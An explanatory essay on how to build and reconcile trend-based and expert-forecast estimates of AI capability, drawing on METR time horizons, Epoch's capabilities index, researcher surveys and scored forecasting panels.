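# Choosing between backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of AI capability and risk

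## What the two kinds of estimate are and why they disagree

Estimates of what AI systems can do, how fast they improve and what harm they might cause come in two kinds. A backward-looking estimate relies on results already measured, and it may extend a past trend unchanged. A forward-looking estimate, such as an expert forecast, relies on judgement or on a model of what will change. The two often disagree, usually because they start from different assumptions.

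Finance has the same split. The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over government bonds. An analyst can estimate it by averaging how much more shares earned than bonds in the past. Or the analyst can calculate the return at which the cash that companies will probably pay out is worth today's share prices, and subtract the bond yield. In *The Price of Risk*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran gave both kinds of estimate for the start of 2026. His estimates from past returns ranged from 5.5% to 14.5%, depending on the period, the way of averaging and the choice of safe asset, while his estimate from prices and expected cash flows was 4.23%.

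Both methods estimate the same equity risk premium, which the valuation firm Kroll (2026) calls "by definition a forward-looking concept". They differ only in the evidence they use. In a crisis, their estimates move in opposite directions. A crash adds a bad year to the record and lowers the historical average, just when investors want more reward for holding shares. The premium implied by prices was 4.2% on 12 September 2008 and almost doubled over the next two months.

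Damodaran also compared both estimates with the returns that followed. Over five and ten years, the implied premium predicted returns best, while the historical premium did worst and tended to move in the opposite direction from later returns. Neither was much use for predicting the coming year. The forward-looking estimate also relies on assumptions. Its inputs include a forecast of earnings growth, according to the data page at NYU's Stern School of Business.

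In AI, "backward-looking" covers both a measurement of progress that has already happened and a trend carried forward, and these have different weaknesses.

Measurements lag behind the models they are used to judge. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced this problem in the system card (the safety report that comes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had to judge whether the new model could drastically speed up AI research, and its index of model capabilities had recently begun rising faster. Anthropic summarized the problem as "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." Whether AI caused the acceleration is disputed, but any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and the new model's effect on its successors lay in the future.

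Extrapolating a trend is backward-looking, even though it produces a figure for the future. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls this "first-order forecasting". The chapter's simpler "zeroth-order" method, which averages three to five similar past cases from what forecasters call a reference class, is also backward-looking. Every number in both methods comes from past data, and the analyst adds only the assumption that whatever drove past results will continue to drive future ones.

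### The measures

Much of the argument about AI progress depends on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

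The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters a lot. For Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's data file as giving a time horizon of 12.0 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Two people could seem to disagree when they are citing different figures for the same model on the same test.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for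 people new to the project, such as a new hire or a contractor, so someone who already knew the code would need less time.

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double while a trend holds. A horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four months.

A capabilities index condenses many tests into one score per model. The need for it comes from the short life of benchmarks, the fixed tests on which developers compare models: Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the time before a typical benchmark saturates, so that it no longer separates the best models, at one to three years. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joined 41 benchmarks into one scale in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners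 compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and estimates all three together from the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope.

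Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch intends ten points to represent the same advance anywhere on the scale, and when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The index also has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, built largely on unpublished tests, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

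### Five kinds of assumption

Estimates disagree because researchers make different choices about what to measure, which data to include, and what shape of trend to fit. Researchers also differ on whether they expect the trend's causes to persist and how they apply the result to real work.

The choice of what to measure can determine an estimate's result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it ignores the quality of the code. Results also depend on the field of work. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR reported time horizons in mathematics close to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

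The choice of data matters because METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, and a few of them can change a result substantially. METR has published about 15% of the tasks, and an analyst worried that these have leaked into training data might reasonably drop them. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon then falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the dropped tasks include a few optimisation tasks at which the model is strong. The longest tasks matter most for the newest models but have the weakest human data. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. The doubling time also depends on the period chosen. It is 196 days over the whole record since 2019 and 131 days from 2023 on, according to the same update.

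The shape of the trend matters more the further ahead an estimate reaches. METR fits an exponential, meaning a constant doubling time, and in its 2025 paper this matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The title of a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, disputes this. METR acknowledges in a note that long-range forecasts depend heavily on the trend's shape. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data with which to set it.

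Time horizons may also be an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, a doubling time that stayed constant as models moved past 30-minute tasks would hide an acceleration in underlying progress.

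A fitted line cannot show whether the causes of a trend will persist. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but still expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Developers could quickly raise the share of computing they spent on this training while that share was small, but they cannot keep doing so indefinitely. Two analysts could therefore accept every data point, and even the fitted rate, and still disagree about 2028. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), does not obviously resolve this disagreement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable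 Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but growth can remain exponential with a longer doubling time.

The same update also gives evidence on how well test results carry over to real work. METR's older tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. For the update, METR added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that benchmark horizons dramatically overstate what models can do on real research tasks, and that the gap is growing. He cites OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, which grew far more slowly from June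 to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam's evidence is closer to actual work than any benchmark, but it covers few companies and includes little or nothing from Anthropic.

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would not be enough to calculate how much a model speeds up research. METR points out that an analyst would also need to know how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output.

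### What a confidence interval leaves out

METR publishes its horizons with wide 95% confidence intervals. For Opus 4.6, Metavert gives an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours around a central figure of 12. METR calculates each interval by resampling, which means it repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from those it has and recalculates the horizon each time. It then reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval captures sampling error, which is how far the estimate might have moved if METR had happened to collect other tasks of the same sort. Adding tasks reduces this error. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times.

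Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the assumptions behind an estimate are right. The interval mostly leaves this doubt out, because every resample goes through the same analysis. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Resampling could not have exposed the mistake, because the error affected every resample.

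METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) re-estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon under other defensible modelling choices. One corrects for noise in the human task times, because that noise can inflate the standard analysis's estimates for the strongest models.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Correcting for noise in task times | 7 h 38 min |
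| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, correcting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR warns against relying on the noise correction, which is very uncertain. Either change alone leaves the horizon well inside the published interval, but both together lower it to the bottom of that interval.

The choice of curve can make a model's estimate fall when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. METR still thinks the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. The interval covers this uncertainty for tasks like those already in the suite, but not whether the suite resembles real work.

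Errors in the human task times affect METR's doubling time less than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it, for instance if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

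A careful estimator can state both kinds of doubt. METR's November 2026 study of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

An analyst does best to build both estimates before judging between them, because neither number shows the assumptions behind it. The analyst starts with an estimate from past results, then makes one from expert forecasts or a model. Risks without a record need separate treatment because they have no trend to extend. The analyst then looks for the assumption that separates the estimates, and only after that chooses one or combines them. Any disagreement that remains should appear in the analyst's report, next to the assumption that causes it. The Anthropic dispute is a case on which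 to try all these steps.

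## Making an estimate from past results

To extend a trend, an analyst chooses a series of results, a period and a shape of curve. For time horizons the usual shape is an exponential: the analyst takes the logarithm of each model's horizon, plots it against the model's release date and fits a straight line,

log₂ H = a + t / T,

where H is the horizon, t the number of days since some starting date, a the height of the line on that date, and T the doubling time. The fit takes seconds. Most of the work lies in the choices before it and the checks after it: whether the slope has changed, how far from the line a new model might land, and whether the method would have predicted results that came later.

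### Choosing the series

Two measures of AI progress can give opposite impressions of the same years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures showing that the best 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 6 hours with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI has also published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this loss barely changed between the same two models, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 on. The loss doesn't reflect any work done after pretraining, which seems to have produced most of the progress in those years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the loss trend is partly an artefact of how it was measured, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text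 to test on.

The best series of past results is the one that bears most directly on the question, provided it has enough points to show a trend. METR's "expenditure horizon" bears more directly than the time horizon on whether AI can do AI research. It is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports results for six models, which tried to shorten the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These results give a rough level of ability, but six models from one round of tests are too few to extrapolate from.

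The main reason to use METR's time horizon is that its record goes back to 2019. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. This objection weakens the horizon as a measure of ability at real work more than it weakens the doubling time, which stays the same if every horizon is wrong by the same factor. An analyst can use METR's series to estimate how fast models are improving at well-specified software tasks, but needs further evidence to say when models will do a researcher's job.

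The analyst must also decide whose trend to measure. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal index. Outside estimates put the model roughly on trend on Epoch's index. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both comparisons rest on the same Anthropic scores, but the first compares Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models and the second with the best models from any company. Anthropic had been behind, so it could beat its own trend just by catching up.

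### What the window does

METR's January 2026 update gave three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on where the fit begins. The table applies each to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

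The forecasts range from about one working week to about five, and the gap widens with time. After two years, the highest forecast would be more than twenty times the lowest.

The doubling times predate METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but the 12-hour figure includes it. Correcting the 89-day doubling time would probably lengthen it by only a few days, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and there were about eight doublings in 2024 and 2025 at that rate.

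The starting point matters more. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon, then measured at about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Those two figures differ by a factor of 2.5, as much as the forecasts from the 2023 and 2024 windows do. Starting a forecast from the fitted line's value is therefore safer than starting from the newest model's own score.

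A long window of past results gives a steadier slope, but it may average over periods in which different things drove progress. A short window follows recent progress more closely but rests on fewer models. The analyst needs a reason for where the window starts that doesn't come from the fit itself. One reason to start in 2024 is that developers began to scale up reinforcement learning around then. OpenAI's flat pretraining loss fits that explanation, since it suggests the gains came from later stages of training.

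*METR time horizons* predicted that this boost would fade, with seven-month doublings returning by the end of 2026. Even then, horizons would have stayed about ten times longer than the old trend implied. But pretraining has since started to improve again. OpenAI attributes its recent gains mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A trend can continue after its original cause fades if another cause replaces it. The capabilities index shows no slowdown so far. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's own estimate, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

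### Testing for a breakpoint

A break in a trend is easy to see in hindsight, but it is also easy to imagine one that isn't there. To test for a break, the analyst fits a single line to the data, then fits two joined lines with the breakpoint at each possible date, and records how much the best two-line fit reduces the error. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and searching many dates will usually find a breakpoint that appears to improve the fit even if the trend never changed. The analyst therefore simulates many datasets from the single line, with the same amount of scatter as the real data, and runs the same search on each. The break is credible only if the search reduces the error more in the real data than in nearly all the simulated datasets.

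When a trend appears to speed up, a second data series showing the same change is often more convincing than a significance test. Epoch's index also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, and it draws on dozens of benchmarks, while METR uses one suite of tasks. The two are not fully independent, since both rely on tasks with clear right answers.

Breaks in a trend are hardest to judge near the end of the data. In its first paper, in March 2025, METR mentioned that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. That figure was speculative because it was based on only six models, but it turned out to be about right. The same problem arose a year later with Mythos Preview. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own research.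 He favoured the first two but thought it was too early to tell.

### The shape of the curve

METR fits an exponential partly because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It rejects the logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Its comparison with linear and hyperbolic curves only covered AI models up to March 2025, so it doesn't show whether growth has since become faster than exponential.

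Critics on LessWrong argue that the data can't show which curve is right. One of them fitted four curves to METR's newer data: an exponential, two that grow faster and one that levels off. All four predicted the AI models' successes and failures about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. The critic then refitted all four to the full record, and they still scored about the same. The older AI models did produce a visible kink in the trend, which no single smooth curve fits well. The critic seems to be right that fit alone can't identify the right curve, and the kink suggests that a single smooth curve may be the wrong choice.

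Comparing two curves shows why the data are so little help. Both pass through 12 hours in February 2026. The first doubles every 120 days. The second also takes 120 days for its current doubling, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
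| February 2027 | 99 hours | 130 hours |
| February 2029 | 6,700 hours | over 100 million hours |

A year back, the curves differ by a factor of 1.4, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. A year ahead, they are still close, and the choice of window affects the estimate much more than the shape of the curve does. Three years ahead, the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape, and the faster curve reaches infinity a few months later.

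So for long forecasts the analyst has to argue from causes. The usual argument for faster-than-exponential growth, made without measurements, is that a model able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too. One of Todd's readers objected, also without measurements, that a junior developer who gets good at tasks of a few weeks wouldn't necessarily be able to guide a project of a million lines of code.

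### Giving a prediction interval

An interval for the doubling time is not an interval for the next model. Even if the analyst knew the slope exactly, new models would land above and below the line. For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard prediction interval is

forecast ± k · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where s is the typical scatter around the line, measured in doublings, t̄ is the average release date, and k is about 2 for a 95% interval, or slightly more with few models. The 1 under the root stands for the new model's own scatter. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the middle of the data.

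Suppose an analyst has 12 models spread evenly over two years, with a scatter of half a doubling, and forecasts one year past the last one. The interval is about 1.5 doublings either way, or a factor of 2.9. Around a forecast of 206 hours, it would run from about 70 to 600 hours, which includes the forecast from the 2023 window but not the one from the 2019 window.

This interval is still too narrow. The formula treats each model as independent, but models from one company share methods, and METR tests all of them on the same tasks. It also takes the window and the shape of the trend as given, so a forecast should give one interval for each defensible window, not only for the one the analyst prefers.

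### Checking it on later results

The most useful check is to forecast results that weren't used to fit the trend. METR's first paper, by Kwa and colleagues in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days over the whole record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, in late November, so the trend predicted a horizon of about 150 minutes. METR's January 2026 table lists its horizon as 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

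The forecast fell slightly below the interval. If the March correction lowered the whole interval by the full 20%, the bottom would be 136 minutes, and the 150-minute forecast would just fit inside. The forecast missed more clearly for Opus 4.6. The same trend predicts about 190 minutes (about 3.2 hours) for February 2026, while METR's corrected interval starts at 5.3 hours. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for that model, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well above the forecast.

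The speculative doubling time of three to five months was more accurate. From the same starting point, it gave a range of 210 to 480 minutes for Opus 4.5, which includes the measured 320. An analyst in March 2025 would have made a better forecast by using this trend, which was based on six models, than by using the longer and better-supported record.

At 80% success, the old trend held for longer. METR's first paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 15 minutes, and extending the trend from there gives 37 minutes for Opus 4.5. The first published figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Opus 4.6, the trend gave about 48 minutes and the measured figure was 70, but that measurement used METR's newer suite, so the comparison is rough. Some readers of *METR time horizons* concluded that noise was inflating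 the recent 50% horizons.

Mythos Preview then broke the pattern. The old trend implied an 80% horizon of about an hour by spring 2026, but METR's chart shows 4 hours for the model. Based on its score on Anthropic's index, Todd had predicted about 6 hours.

An analyst should repeat this exercise at several past dates, using only the data available on each, and record the misses. If results fall outside the stated intervals much more often than they should, the intervals are too narrow, even if they match the formula.

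### Comparing the trend with real work

All these checks compare one test score with another. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares test scores with work inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. METR's time horizons, extrapolated from index scores, are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He argues that this gap is widening.

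OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw a logistic curve through the two success rates, as METR does with its tasks, we get these horizons:

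| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve is crude because it rests on two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to draw it. Still, the calculation supports Naam's claim that real horizons at 80% are only minutes long. His figure of 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the match is closer than it should be. The calculation also supports his claim of slow growth, but that claim depends on his choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's doubling times for the 2019 and 2023 windows.

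The two rates diverge because the curve has become flatter. Agents improved more on long tasks than on moderately long ones, and the kind of work now seems to matter a lot. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. If agents fail at a fifth of even the shortest tasks for reasons unrelated to length, no 80% horizon exists, however well they do on long ones. The 50% figure may be more useful for work that people can check easily, but Naam's choice is better when mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

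Part of Naam's gap also comes from whose working time the horizon is based on. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. That would still be a shortfall, roughly the size one would expect from messier tasks.

Neither company's data is strong evidence of a trend yet. Google has published results for only one period, so they can't show growth. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, iXBT reports. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports, so an analyst shouldn't join the two series. *Research acceleration: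 The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the September report, counted tasks as successes even when people had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Evidence from outside the companies agrees with Naam's about the level of AI capability. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two cases are a very small sample, but the results on judgement tasks in METR's November update are consistent with these findings.

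A forecast of 83 hours on METR's tasks therefore doesn't imply that an agent will do two weeks of a researcher's work, though METR's doubling times may still be correct.

### When a trend deserves trust

A past trend is worth extending if new models from more than one developer have scored within a range the analyst predicted beforehand, the test still includes tasks the best models fail, and whatever drove the growth is still growing. Even then, analysts should extend a trend in time horizons by only about a year. Beyond that, changing only the period of past data used to fit the trend changes the estimate too much for most decisions.

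One model off the trend line is weak evidence of a break, but several in a row on the same side are much stronger evidence, especially if the miss shows up at both success rates and in another series, and if people knew of a cause before they saw the data. The speed-up of 2024 passes most of these tests, though it was slow to appear at the 80% success rate. The case for a further speed-up in 2026 is weaker on public evidence, because it rests heavily on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is not far above Epoch's 14. Data from inside Anthropic strengthen the case. Infobae reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's own figure is higher, at 1.9, because METR included unreleased models.

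Some apparent breaks in a trend come from the test itself. Scores on MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark, stopped rising at around 93%, largely because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When METR's suite runs out of hard tasks, the uncertainty interval around its estimate widens, so a jump in the central figure may be noise. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers would take the job. A change of method can also look like a change in the pace of progress, so the analyst should rescore older models under the new method before concluding that the trend has broken.

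The test's limits also make forecasts of the 80% horizon easier to check than forecasts of the 50% horizon. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and all three forecasts of the 50% horizon for February 2027 exceed that. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at much the same rate as the 50% horizon. Starting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, the three doubling times give 80% horizons of about 4, 8 and 20 hours for February 2027. Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours by spring 2026, most of a year ahead of the slowest forecast.

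## Making an estimate from expert forecasts and models

A researcher may know of a training method that no released model uses yet, or of a shortage that will slow next year's models. A trend fitted to past results won't reflect either until the method or shortage has affected results. Analysts gather this kind of knowledge by surveying researchers, running panels of forecasters and scoring their answers, or building models that calculate a date from estimated inputs.

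### Surveys of researchers

Researchers can answer questions that no series of past results covers, such as when machines will outperform people at every task. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey that began in 2016. The organisers email people who recently published at leading AI venues and give each person a random selection of questions. Some respondents name the year by which a milestone will have a given chance, such as 50%, of being feasible (which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing). Others give the probability that it will be feasible by a given year (the fixed-years framing). To combine the answers, an analyst can fit a curve of probability against time for each respondent and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

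The survey covers two milestones that sound almost the same. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
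|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the two dates are 56 years apart in the latest round. Their order makes little sense, because an occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that do every task better should also be able to do every occupation. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the survey's researchers, who were also puzzled by the 2023 results and made much the same point. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

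The two questions therefore give dates that differ by more than either date changed from one round to the next. But both dates moved earlier each time. If a question's wording biases every round in the same way, it distorts the dates more than the change between rounds, so an analyst can trust the direction of movement more than either date.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, reports that some analysts found forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked, though the finding rests on few predictions. AI Impacts' respondents don't fit that pattern well. They put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. If they had kept their 2016 date, it would have been 37 years away in 2024.

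Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Their underrepresentation probably pushes the survey towards later dates, since Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. On the other hand, people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers, which could push the survey towards earlier dates.

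One of the 2024 answers already looked badly wrong when AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, also in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to validate it, but Todd counts hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October.

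Knowing a field also doesn't make someone good at predicting it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey round, cautions that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. An analyst can find out who forecasts well only by asking questions that will soon have answers.

### Panels with scored forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. They answer a new set of questions each month, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Each question must specify a quantity, a date and a source that will settle the answer. Members can give probabilities or a range of values, which the organisers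 later compare with what happened.

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. Lower is better. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, gave AI a 7% chance of a major mathematical breakthrough of this kind by December 2027. If OpenAI's proof holds up, his score on that question is 0.86. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25. But one bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 7% chance should happen 7% of the time.

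A panel can also estimate how likely a trend is to break, which a fitted line cannot do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

Todd compared some of LEAP's forecasts with results up to October 2026. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Where the table gives Todd's own forecast, he was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel.

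| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

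Superforecasters are people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. They and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The forecasts were much closer on revenue and use at work than on benchmarks. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

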